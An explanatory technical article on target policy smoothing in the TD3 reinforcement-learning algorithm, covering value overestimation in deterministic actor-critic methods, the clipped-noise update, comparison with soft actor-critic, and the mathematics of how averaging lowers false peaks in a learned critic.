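# Target policy smoothing in reinforcement learning: protection against value errors and effect on policy robustness

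## Why does a deterministic policy exploit errors in a learned value function?

Target policy smoothing is a technique in reinforcement learning for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the torques on a robot's joints. During training, it adds clipped random noise to the agent's next action when the algorithm computes the target values from which its value estimator learns. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* as part of an algorithm called TD3, short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient. They were concerned that a policy can settle on actions that look good only because the value estimate is wrong there. They also briefly suggested that smoothing might help in random environments where an agent can fail outright. Smoothing may steady learning, change which policy counts as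 best, or make the finished policy better able to withstand disturbances, but evidence for one of these effects does not establish the others.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a number r called the reward, and arrives in a new state s′. For a simulated walking robot, the state might consist of joint angles and speeds, the action of torques, and the reward mostly of forward progress. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

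R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Fujimoto and colleagues used 0.99, which discounts a reward 100 steps away to about 37% of its value.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. The Q-function Q(s, a), or action value, is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys a recursive relation, the Bellman equation. For a deterministic policy this relation is

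Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ]

where E denotes the average over whatever is random in the environment. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. In most tasks of interest nobody can tabulate the Q-function, so a neural network, the critic, estimates it.

An agent with a handful of possible actions can compare the critic's estimates for all of them and choose the action with the highest one, as the classic algorithm Q-learning does. This is impossible when actions are continuous. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) gave the example of an arm with seven joints. Even if each joint has only three settings, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations to compare at every step, and finer control requires many more.

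Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, had already found a way to avoid the search. They used a second function, the actor, which maps each state directly to an action, and they adjusted it a little at a time in the direction that raises the Q-function:

∇φ J = E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇φ π(s) ], with the slope ∇ₐQ at a = π(s)

Here J is the expected return and φ is the actor's parameters. The first factor is the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action, evaluated at the action the actor currently chooses. The second factor converts a desired change in the action into a change in the parameters. The update moves the action up this local slope without comparing distant actions.

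Silver and colleagues proved that this is the true gradient of the return when Q is the true Q-function. They warned that if Q is only an estimate, the update may not follow the true gradient, or even point in a direction that increases the return. They described a class of critics for which an estimate still gives the true gradient, but the general-purpose neural networks used in later algorithms don't belong to that class.

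Lillicrap and colleagues built the method into an algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), with neural networks for both actor and critic. It learned more than 20 simulated control tasks with one set of settings. It is still in use: *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes it among methods for steering a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. DDPG keeps a record (s, a, r, s′) of every step in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it for training. For each record it computes a learning target

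y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′))

and adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y. If s′ is a failure state that ends the episode, the target is simply r. Q′ and π′ are the target networks, copies of the critic and the actor that trail behind the originals. After each update every copied parameter θ′ becomes τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, where θ is the current parameter and τ is small (0.005 in the version of Fujimoto and colleagues). Without these copies, each change to the critic would immediately alter the targets it learns from, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning then went very poorly in many environments. While collecting data, the agent also adds exploration noise to its actions, since a deterministic policy would otherwise try only one action in each state. That noise plays no part in the learning target.

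The target combines the reward r, which comes from the environment, with Q′(s′, π′(s′)), which is the critic's own earlier estimate. Using an estimate in the target, called bootstrapping, lets an error in one state's value spread to other states.

### Why random errors do not cancel

If an agent chose its actions without regard to the critic's estimates, estimates that were too high for some actions and too low for others would average out. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these errors do not average out when the algorithm takes the highest estimate.

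Suppose a state offers ten actions, each truly worth 10. The critic's estimate for each is off by an independent random amount, anywhere from −1 to +1 with equal probability. A typical estimate is right on average. The highest of the ten is almost always too high, since it falls below 10 only when all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. For n actions and errors of at most ε, the expected excess of the highest estimate is

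ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

or 9/11 ≈ 0.82 in this case. The reason is that n random points divide an interval, on average, into n + 1 equal parts, so the largest error lies one part below the top: 1 − 2/11 = 9/11. An algorithm that takes the maximum therefore values the state at about 10.82, although no action there is worth more than 10.

The overestimation bias is worst when all actions have equal true values. If one action is better than the rest by more than the errors can offset, the maximum still selects it and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be small in board games, where few moves are good, and large in navigation, where many movements are roughly equivalent. Continuous control looks more like navigation, since a torque of 0.50 and a torque of 0.51 usually have almost the same value. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* related the bias to the winner's curse in auctions,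 where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the value of the goods.

The errors need not be random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) gave ten actions identical true values in every state and fitted a polynomial to noise-free samples of each action's value at a small set of states. The polynomials were still wrong between the sampled states, in different places for different actions, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial that matched every sample had larger errors between them, which is a concern for neural networks because they are also flexible. The paper also proves that if the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error C, the highest exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused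 the errors.

Errors in learned values differ across states and actions, so they can change how actions rank. Overestimating every value by the same amount would do no damage, because the ranking would stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues examined DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on six Atari games and found value estimates well above the returns the agent obtained. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

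### How a false peak spreads

DDPG has no step that takes a maximum over actions, so it is fair to ask whether any of this applies. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, for small enough updates. They compared two versions of the actor after one step of training. The first, π₁, follows the slope of the critic. The second, π₂, follows the slope of the true Q-function, which nobody has in practice. By the critic's estimates π₁ does at least as well as π₂, because it took the steepest step up the critic. By the true values π₂ does at least as well as π₁, for the same reason. If the critic does not undervalue π₂ on average, the inequalities join up:

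critic's value of π₁ ≥ critic's value of π₂ ≥ true value of π₂ ≥ true value of π₁

So the critic's estimate of the updated actor's value is at or above the true value. The middle inequality is an assumption, and it would fail if the critic's estimates were already too low. The proof also shows only the direction of the bias in a single step. The bias must grow to cause serious harm, and the loop between actor and critic can make it grow.

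Suppose every action between −1 and 1 in state s′ has a true value of 10. The critic estimates this correctly except at a narrow peak near 0.3, about 0.1 wide, where its estimate rises to 15. If the actor's current action is −0.5, the slope there is zero and the peak has no effect. If the action is 0.27, the estimate slopes up towards 0.3, and successive updates move the action to the top of the peak. "Exploiting" an error means only that training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates.

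The target actor π′ follows the actor some updates later. Every record in the replay buffer that leads into s′ then has the learning target r + 0.99 × 15 instead of r + 0.99 × 10, so the target is 4.95 too high. The critic learns this excess for the preceding state and action, and therefore overvalues reaching s′. The actor's updates in that preceding state then push it towards the action that leads to s′. Once the actor takes that action, records from one step earlier receive an excess of about 4.90, and ten steps back from s′ the excess can still be about 4.5.

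New experience can break the loop. If the agent tries actions near 0.3 in s′ and receives ordinary rewards, the estimate there should fall. But each update reduces the error only on a small batch of records, and Fujimoto and colleagues noted that this guarantees nothing about estimates outside the batch. The agent also rarely visits exactly the same state twice in a continuous state space, so the correction depends on how the network generalises from similar states.

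Errors in a value estimate can accumulate even without a conspicuous peak. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that the critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of the errors left by training at each later step. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Thrun and Schwartz had earlier seen a similar effect in a simulated robot that earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. With one type of neural network, the learned values frequently exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more.

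### Why determinism adds to the problem

When a policy spreads its choices over several actions, its learning target reflects, on average, the critic's estimates for all of them. A deterministic policy's target uses the estimate for only one action, so in the example above it includes the full excess of 5 even though the critic is right about 95% of the available actions.

Relying on a single action in each state may also reduce the number of samples the method needs. Silver and colleagues showed that the deterministic policy gradient is the limit of the stochastic one as the spread of actions shrinks to zero. The stochastic gradient averages over both states and actions, while the deterministic gradient averages only over states and so loses the averaging that would have diluted a narrow peak in the learned value function.

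Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a deterministic policy can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate, and they connect this overfitting with unstable targets as well as high ones. Where the critic's estimate changes sharply with the action, a slight shift in the target actor's action can greatly change the target. According to Spinning Up's tutorial *Twin Delayed DDPG*, the policy quickly exploits such a peak and then behaves in a brittle or incorrect way.

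### Measurements of overestimation in DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues compared their trained critics' estimates with the returns the agents obtained in test episodes. On simple tasks the estimates were accurate and showed no systematic bias. On harder tasks they were worse, though the policies were often still good.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG on two harder tasks, Hopper and Walker2d, in which a simulated one-legged and a two-legged robot learn to move forward. Over a million steps of training, they compared the critic's average estimate across 10,000 states with an estimate of the true value. To get the true value, they ran 1,000 episodes with the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer, and averaged the discounted returns. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks, but the paper shows this as a pair of curves and does not state the size of the excess.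 Because the curves average over many states, they confirm that the critic overestimates but cannot distinguish narrow peaks from broad errors that raise the estimates for all nearby actions together.

Another of their experiments tests the feedback loop more directly. On Hopper, they trained critics with target networks that updated at different speeds, including τ = 1, which is equivalent to having no target networks. When the policy was fixed, the estimates were more volatile at τ = 1, but all the critics converged in a similar way. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-updating targets made the estimates diverge wildly. The actor made otherwise tolerable critic errors destructive by optimizing against them. The experiment covers only one task, but it isolates the actor's contribution well.

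The problem has persisted since DDPG's popularity peaked. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from much the same explanation, that greedy policy updates amplify early errors and recursion then spreads them.

### The three changes in TD3

Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced overestimation for discrete actions by using one network to select the next action and another to evaluate it. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the equivalent in an actor-critic method and found little improvement, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain nearly alike. Their alternative, TD3, adds clipped double Q-learning, delayed actor updates and target policy smoothing to DDPG.

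Clipped double Q-learning trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the learning target, so a falsely high value enters the target in full only if both critics share the error. The smaller estimate may be too low, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that underestimation usually does less harm because it may slow improvement, while overestimation draws the actor towards actions that only appear better.

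Delayed actor updates change the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so the critics' errors can shrink before the next actor update exploits them.

Even with both changes, the target still depends on the estimates at one exact action, and two critics trained on the same replay buffer can make the same mistake there. Target policy smoothing addresses that dependence by adding noise to π′(s′) before the critics evaluate it.

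## How is target policy smoothing carried out?

The noise enters at a single step of the critic update, and the rest of the update works as it would without smoothing.

### One critic update

Each record (s, a, r, s′) in a training batch also carries a flag d, which is 1 if s′ is a failure state that ended the episode and 0 otherwise. For each record, the algorithm computes a noisy next action ã and then the learning target y:

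ã = clip( π′(s′) + clip(ε, −c, c), a_low, a_high ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

y = r + γ(1 − d) · min( Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã) )

Here clip(x, low, high) leaves x alone if it lies between the two limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a_low and a_high are the smallest and largest permitted actions. In pseudocode:

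```
draw a random batch of records (s, a, r, s′, d) from the replay buffer
for each record:
    a′ ← π′(s′)                           # target actor's action
    ε  ← random draw from N(0, σ²)        # smoothing noise
    ε  ← clip(ε, −c, c)                   # noise clip
    ã  ← clip(a′ + ε, a_low, a_high)      # action clip
    q  ← min(Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã))      # smaller target-critic value
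    y  ← r + γ(1 − d)q                    # learning target
adjust Q₁ and Q₂ to reduce the batch average of
    (Q₁(s, a) − y)² + (Q₂(s, a) − y)²
```

If the action has several components, such as one torque per joint, each component gets its own noise sample. Both target critics evaluate the same noisy action, and both current critics learn towards the same y. *Source code for stable_baselines3.td3.td3*, from the open-source library Stable-Baselines3, treats y as a constant, so this step changes only the two critics. The actor's update raises the first critic's estimate at π(s) without added noise, so smoothing affects the actor only through what the critics have learned.

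Fujimoto and colleagues define the ideal target as an average over all possible noise. TD3 estimates that average from a single noise draw each time it uses a record, although an implementation could average several draws. One draw gives a crude estimate, but the algorithm reuses records many times. In the original experiments, the replay buffer kept the agent's entire history, and the critics trained on 100 randomly chosen records at every time step. A record from step 100,000 would be used about 230 times by step 1,000,000, with new noise each time.

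When s′ is a failure state, the factor (1 − d) removes the next state's value, so the noise has no effect on the target. When an episode ends because it reaches its time limit, Fujimoto and colleagues keep the next state's value in the target, since a robot still walking when time runs out has not failed. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 per step and could continue indefinitely, so that its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With d = 0, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, whereas d = 1 would reduce it to 1, the same as if the robot had fallen.

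### The original settings

Fujimoto and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.2, clipped at c = 0.5. These values suit actions scaled to [−1, 1], where the standard deviation is a tenth of the full range and the noise can move an action by at most a quarter of the range. If torques ran from −10 to 10, the same σ would be only 1% of the range, so the user would have to rescale the actions or the noise.

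The paper gives the noise as N(0, 0.2), which is ambiguous because the second number in this notation often stands for the variance. If 0.2 were the variance, the standard deviation would be about 0.45, and about 26% of draws would fall outside ±0.5. Implementations use 0.2 as the standard deviation. The Spinning Up and Stable-Baselines3 documentation defines the setting that way, and PFRL, another open-source library, multiplies a standard normal draw by 0.2.

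### A worked update

Take a record with r = 1, d = 0 and γ = 0.99, and an action with one component, for which the target actor chooses 0.9. Suppose the noise draw is −0.12. It lies within ±0.5, and the resulting action, 0.78, lies within [−1, 1], so neither clip changes anything. If the target critics value this action at 50 and 47, the smaller value gives

y = 1 + 0.99 × 47 = 47.53

If the current critics estimate Q(s, a) at 48 and 46.5, the update moves both estimates towards 47.53, lowering the first and raising the second.

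Now suppose the draw is 0.62. A draw at least this high occurs only about once in 1,000 draws. The noise clip reduces the 0.62 to 0.5. The sum is then 1.4, which the action clip reduces to 1.0, so the target critics evaluate the action 1.0. If they again return 50 and 47, the target is again 47.53.

The noise clip keeps the evaluated action close to the one the target actor chose. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so without the clip a target would occasionally be based on an action quite unlike the policy's own. For example, a draw of −0.62 would move the action from 0.9 to 0.28, but the clip stops it at 0.4. At the original settings, the clip mostly guards against outliers. Its limits are 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so it affects about 1.2% of draws and lowers the standard deviation of the noise only from 0.2 to 0.198. For a robot controlled by six torques, it changes at least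 one torque in about 7% of targets.

The action clip prevents the target from depending on actions the agent cannot take. The replay buffer contains no such actions, such as 1.4, so training never directly corrects the critic's estimates for them, and any error would pass into y. Fujimoto and colleagues give this reason in their supplement, but the algorithm listing in their main text omits the action clip, so an implementation based only on that listing would sometimes evaluate impossible actions. Stable-Baselines3 and PFRL both include the clip.

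### Bias at the action limits

The action clip makes the noise lopsided when the target action is close to a limit. If π′(s′) is already 1.0, every positive draw leaves the action at 1.0 and only negative draws change it. The average evaluated action is then

1 − σ/√(2π) ≈ 1 − 0.08 = 0.92

For a target action of 0.9, the average smoothed action is about 0.86. For target actions between −0.5 and 0.5, the noise cannot move the action past a limit, so there is no bias.

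The shift matters when the critic's estimate slopes towards the limit. Suppose the estimate rises by a steady 10 per unit of action. In the middle of the range, positive and negative noise cancel, so the average value stays the same. At 1.0, the average falls by about 0.8, even though the estimate has no peak there to smooth. TD3 therefore tends to slightly underestimate the return the policy would get without noise in states where full torque is the best choice.

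Noise is also less effective at moving an action away from a value error when the action is at a limit. Half of the draws leave a target action of 1.0 unchanged, so about half of the targets would include the full error from a false peak at that limit. The problem is smaller when several components are at their limits together, because each component gets its own draw. With six components at their limits, all six stay unchanged in only one target out of 64.

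### Smoothing noise and exploration noise

TD3 adds random noise in two places, and the notation makes them easy to confuse. In the algorithm listing by Fujimoto and colleagues, σ is the standard deviation of the exploration noise, but the smoothing formula in their text uses σ for the smoothing noise.

The agent executes actions with exploration noise added, and the replay buffer stores each noisy action with the resulting reward and next state. Smoothing noise enters only the calculation of y, so the agent never executes ã and the buffer never stores it. Either kind of noise can be used without the other. In Stable-Baselines3, smoothing noise is on by default with σ = 0.2, while exploration noise is off unless the user supplies it.

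In the original experiments, exploration noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, half that of the smoothing noise (σ), and test episodes had no noise. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the critic learns the value of a noisy policy whose noise depends on σ. The critic's estimates therefore describe a noisier policy than those used to collect data and to run tests.

Exploration noise still affects smoothing indirectly, because it helps determine which actions the critics have data on. About a third of smoothing draws exceed 0.2 in magnitude, compared with only about 5% of exploration draws. Many of the noisy target actions may therefore lie where the buffer holds little recent experience. The gap is probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because the buffer also contains actions from earlier policies and from an initial period of purely random behaviour, which lasted 1,000 or 10,000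 steps depending on the task. But where data are sparse, smoothing averages over value estimates that may be poor.

### Sampling in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC), developed at about the same time as TD3, averages over next actions without separate smoothing noise because its policy is stochastic. For each state, the actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the algorithm draws the action from it. SAC trains this policy to maximise a combination of return and entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are.

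The current form of SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), uses the learning target

y = r + γ(1 − d) · [ min( Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã) ) − α log π(ã|s′) ], with ã drawn from π(·|s′)

The term −α log π(ã|s′) is the entropy bonus, which is larger for actions the policy is less likely to choose, and α sets its weight. The rest of the target resembles TD3's, including the use of the smaller of two critic values. According to OpenAI's tutorial *Soft Actor-Critic*, SAC needs no explicit smoothing because the randomness of its policy has a similar effect.

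TD3 and SAC both choose the next action afresh instead of taking it from the replay buffer. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) explain that this lets SAC learn from old data because the current policy enters the target only through the action at the next state, so it doesn't matter which policy produced the record. The same reasoning applies to TD3, which uses its noisy target actor in place of SAC's current policy.

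SAC also keeps its actions within the permitted range differently. As *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, it passes each draw through tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. This squeezes draws together near a limit instead of piling them up exactly on it. The average action still shifts inwards, because tanh flattens towards the limits.

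During training, SAC samples actions from the same policy to compute the target and to collect data, so it has no separate smoothing and exploration noise. At test time it normally uses the policy's mean action, so it too runs a deterministic policy whose critic learned from noisy actions.

TD3 and SAC also differ in the amount of noise. TD3 applies the same σ in every state, while SAC learns a standard deviation for each state and can act more randomly where the choice of action matters less. In *OffCon³*, Ball and Roberts (2021) compared the algorithms under matched settings and gave SAC an average entropy target of −1 per action component. A normal distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09. This calculation ignores tanh and the variation between states, but it suggests that SAC typically averaged over a range less than half as wide as TD3's.

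SAC's noise persists because of the entropy objective. Ball and Roberts also trained a stochastic policy without that objective on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The policy's variance quickly fell towards zero, which effectively turned the algorithm into DDPG. Random deviations from the best action lower the return, so training shrinks the noise if the actor controls it and nothing rewards randomness. In TD3 the user fixes σ, so the actor cannot reduce it.

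## Why does averaging over nearby actions lower sharp peaks?

Each learning target depends on a single noisy action, but over many targets with different noise the critic learns their average. For a record whose next state s′ does not end the episode, that average is

ȳ = r + γE[ Q′(s′, π′(s′) + ε) ]

Here E averages over the smoothing noise ε, and Q′ is the smaller of the two target critics' estimates, treated as one function of the action. The critics learn by reducing squared errors. While the target networks stay fixed, an estimate Q(s, a) has the expected squared error

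E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ] = (Q(s, a) − ȳ)² + Var(y)

where Var(y) is the variance of the target from one noise draw to the next. Changing Q(s, a) does not change Var(y), so the error is smallest when Q(s, a) equals ȳ.

Smoothing therefore replaces the critic's value at one exact action with a weighted average of its values at nearby actions. With one action component and σ = 0.2, actions within 0.2 of the target action carry about 68% of the weight. In the earlier example of a false peak near 0.3, if the peak is 0.1 wide at half its height, smoothing reduces the average excess in the target from 4.95 to about 1.03.

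### How much of a false peak remains

The general calculation uses a bell-shaped bump in the critic's estimate, with its centre at the target action. At distance x from the centre, the critic overrates the action by

h · exp(−x²/(2w²))

The height h is the error at the centre, and w measures the width. At distance w the error is 61% of h, and at 2w it is 14%. Ignoring the noise clip and the action clip, the average error is the integral of this curve multiplied by the probability density of the noise:

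∫ h · exp(−ε²/(2w²)) · exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dε = h · w/√(w² + σ²)

Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ lowers a bump of height h and width w. If the bump is much narrower than the noise, the remaining height is close to h · w/σ, so halving the width halves what remains. If the bump is much wider than the noise, nearly all of its height remains.

When the action has d components and the bump has the same width w in all of them, the factors for the separate noise draws multiply, and the average error is

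h · (w/√(w² + σ²))^d

With h = 10 and σ = 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| Width w | Average error, one component | Average error, six components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 8.9 |

Each component's permitted range is only 2 wide, so a bump with w = 1 covers most of it, and smoothing barely changes an error that wide.

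Averaging lowers the peak much more with six action components because the combined noise moves the action further. Six independent draws with σ = 0.2 typically move it a total distance of about 0.49, well outside a bump with w = 0.2. But this only works if the bump is narrow in every component, and a neural network's errors may not be. Suppose the critic overrates a certain torque at one joint whatever the other five joints do. The error then forms a ridge, and only noise on that joint can move the action off it. Averaging lowers a ridge of width 0.2 from 10 to 7.1, compared with 1.25 for a bump that is narrow in all six components.

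Averaging spreads the error out as well as lowering it. At distance x from the centre, the smoothed error is

h · w/√(w² + σ²) · exp(−x²/(2(w² + σ²)))

The smoothed error is a lower bump of width √(w² + σ²), with the same area as the original. For h = 10 and w = 0.02, a target action 0.2 away from the centre has almost no error without smoothing and an average error of 0.6 with it. If target actions fell at random places, smoothing would raise some targets and lower others, and the average error would stay the same. But the actor's training moves actions towards false peaks, where smoothing lowers the targets. Smoothing also makes false dips shallower, but the actor tends to move away from dips, so its actions seldom stay in one. Smoothing lowers a real narrow optimum in the same way as a false one.

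Smoothing also reduces the sensitivity described in the first section, because the target value changes less when the actor shifts the target action slightly. For the bump with w = 0.02, a shift of 0.04 away from the centre reduces the error from 10 to 1.35 without smoothing, but reduces the average error only from 1.00 to 0.98 with smoothing. Smoothing lowers the steepest slope on the bump from about 303 per unit of action to about 3.

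### Ripples and fine detail

Errors in a neural network's estimates need not look like isolated bumps. A more general description treats the critic's estimate as a sum of waves across the range of actions, with long waves for its broad shape and short waves for fine detail. Averaging over normal noise leaves each wave in place and multiplies its height by

exp(−2π²σ²/L²)

where L is the wavelength. At σ = 0.2, a wave of length 1.6 keeps about 73% of its height, a wave of length 0.8 keeps 29%, and a wave of length 0.4 keeps less than 1%.

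*Band-limited Soft Actor Critic Model* (Campo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this description to SAC, noting that averaging over a normally distributed policy is a convolution, the operation used to blur images, and acts as a low-pass filter. The paper estimates that this filter suppresses frequencies above about π/(2σ), or wavelengths shorter than 4σ, which is 0.8 at TD3's setting. The cutoff is gradual, as the figures above show. Averaging merges two peaks if they are closer together than the spread of the policy.

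Campo and colleagues were concerned that SAC's averaging protects the actor more than the critic. SAC's actor update averages over sampled actions, which makes the actor less likely to move toward narrow peaks, but the critic can still learn those peaks eventually. Fine detail is harder to learn and may vary more, and they argue that this variation can affect the critic's estimate of the broad shape. They therefore filter the target critic as well, and report that this improved returns and made them more stable in a number of simulated tasks. Because SAC already draws its next action at random, these results show the effect of adding smoothing to an existing average and do not measure the effect of TD3's noise.

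Nachum and colleagues smoothed the current critic instead of the target critic. Fujimoto and colleagues cite their work as a concurrent version of the idea.

### Noise in individual targets

The formulas so far describe the average over all possible noise, whereas TD3 uses one draw per target. For the bump with h = 10 and w = 0.02, about 8% of draws land within 0.02 of the centre and produce targets with an error of more than 6 before discounting. About three quarters of draws produce an error below 0.1. The average error is 1.0, but the standard deviation is about 2.5.

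Without smoothing, every one of these targets would have the same error of 10 as long as the critic and the target action stayed the same. Smoothing therefore adds randomness to individual targets wherever the critic's estimate is uneven. Fujimoto and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to reduce variance. They mean the variance caused by errors in the critic, which smoothing does reduce.

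The added noise does little harm if the critic averages over enough draws. With 100 independent draws for the same next state, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.25. Fujimoto and colleagues rely on averaging within each batch, but a batch of 100 records usually contains 100 different next states with one draw each. The draws average out only to the extent that the critic generalises across similar states or training returns to the same record with new noise. By then the target critic has changed, so the critic follows a moving average instead of settling on the exact value of ȳ.

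Campo and colleagues compute an average over nearby actions explicitly, using a filter that varies one action component at a time. With five positions for each of six components, this takes 5 × 6 = 30 evaluations, whereas a full grid would take 5⁶ = 15,625. The filter adds no sampling noise, but it leaves out actions that differ from the central one in several components at once. TD3's single draw changes all the components together and requires no more computation than evaluating the original action.

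### Curvature at the target action

For errors that are wide compared with the noise, a simpler formula shows how much smoothing lowers the target. With one action component, the critic's estimate near an action a is approximately

Q(a + ε) ≈ Q(a) + εQ′(a) + ½ε²Q″(a)

In this formula only, the marks on Q stand for the first and second derivatives, that is, the slope and the curvature. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the slope term averages to zero. The average of ε² is σ², which leaves

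E[ Q(a + ε) ] ≈ Q(a) + (σ²/2) · Q″(a)

When the action has several components, the second derivative becomes the sum of the second derivatives in each component. The terms that combine two components drop out because the noise in each component is drawn independently.

At a smooth maximum, the second derivatives are zero or negative, so averaging lowers the value by about σ²/2 times the magnitude of the curvature. At σ = 0.2, σ²/2 is 0.02. If the estimate near its maximum is 100 − 5x², where x is the distance from the best action, the second derivative is −10 and smoothing lowers the value by 0.2. For the sharper maximum 100 − 50x², smoothing lowers the value by 2, so a state with this maximum gets a lower target even though both maxima are 100.

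The formula fails for the narrowest peaks, which are the main reason for using smoothing. At the top of the earlier bump, the second derivative is −h/w². For h = 10 and w = 1, the formula gives 9.8, which matches the exact result. For w = 0.2 it gives 5.0, but the exact average is 7.1. For w = 0.02 it gives −490, but the exact average is 1.0. The formula assumes that the curvature at the centre stays the same across the whole range of the noise, but a narrow bump flattens out well within that range.

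The networks that Fujimoto and colleagues used are built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a critic consists of linear pieces joined at creases, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the creases. Smoothing still lowers its peaks. If the estimate falls by 10 per unit of action on both sides of a pointed maximum, the average at σ = 0.2 is about 1.6 below the top. For these networks, the effect of smoothing depends on the overall bending across the range of the noise, which the second derivative at a single point can miss entirely.

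Ball and Roberts derive the same expansion, but for the objective of an actor that adds noise to its own actions. They compare the average value of such an actor, J_R, with the value J_D of the same actor without noise:

J_R ≈ J_D + (σ²/2) · E[ ∂²Q/∂a² ]

The last term is negative for a well-trained actor near a maximum, so noise lowers the objective. Ball and Roberts argue that, because σ is fixed, the gap can shrink only if Q becomes smoother in the action. They compare TD3's noise to a regulariser that limits how sharply Q can bend.

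The algebra also applies to TD3's target, which contains an average over noisy actions. The conclusion about training is harder to justify. TD3's actor update contains no noise, and its critic is trained only to match the targets, so neither maximises J_R. Neither update has a term that rewards lower curvature. A sharp maximum at the next state lowers the target for the state before it, but that update does not directly flatten the maximum.

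### Does smoothing penalise steep slopes?

A related interpretation treats smoothing as a penalty on the critic's slope. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that it is equivalent to adding a term of the form

σ²‖∇ₐQ‖²

to the critic's loss, where ∇ₐQ is the slope of the estimate with respect to the action. A penalty like this encourages Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output of a function never changes by more than some constant k times the change in its input.

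Their derivation starts from ordinary regression. A network f learns to predict a number y from an input x, and training adds small random noise ξ to the input. Expanding the squared error to second order and averaging over the noise gives

E[ (y − f(x + ξ))² ] ≈ (y − f(x))² + σ² Σᵢ [ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² − (y − f(x)) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ]

The first term in the square brackets penalises slopes. The second involves curvature, and Blondé and colleagues drop it based on an earlier result by Chris Bishop, who showed that training with small input noise amounts to penalising only first derivatives. Intuitively, once the network fits well, the errors y − f(x) are positive about as often as negative, so the curvature term averages out. Blondé and colleagues then apply the result to target policy smoothing "by direct analogy".

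The analogy fails because the noise enters in a different place. In the regression example, it changes the input of the network that is learning. In TD3, the critic receives the recorded action a without noise, and the noise changes the input of the target critic, which supplies the number to be learned. The right calculation starts from the formula at the beginning of this section, in which the expected squared error is (Q(s, a) − ȳ)² plus Var(y). For small noise,

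Var(y) ≈ γ²σ²‖∇ₐQ′(s′, π′(s′))‖²

where Q′ again denotes the target critic. Apart from the factor γ², this is the squared slope that Blondé and colleagues describe, and it really is part of the expected loss. But it contains only the parameters of the target networks, which stay frozen while the critic learns. Its derivative with respect to the current critic's parameters is zero, so it doesn't push the critic to become flatter. If the target critic's slope is 10 per unit of action and σ = 0.2, the term adds about 3.9 to the expected loss whatever the current critic's estimates are.

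Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty applies to the target critic's parameters. They argue that a property imposed on either critic should eventually reach the other, because the target critic slowly follows the current one and the current critic learns from the target critic's values. This argument requires an update that makes the target critic flatter, but the target critic changes only by copying parameters from the current critic, and neither the copying nor the current critic's own update reduces the squared slope.

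Two simple cases show the difference between smoothing and a slope penalty. If the target critic's estimate rises in a straight line across the middle of the action range, smoothing leaves the average target there unchanged, while a slope penalty would flatten the line. If every episode ends after one step, every target is just the reward r, so smoothing has no effect. The critic can still learn a sharp peak over actions, and a slope penalty would lower it.

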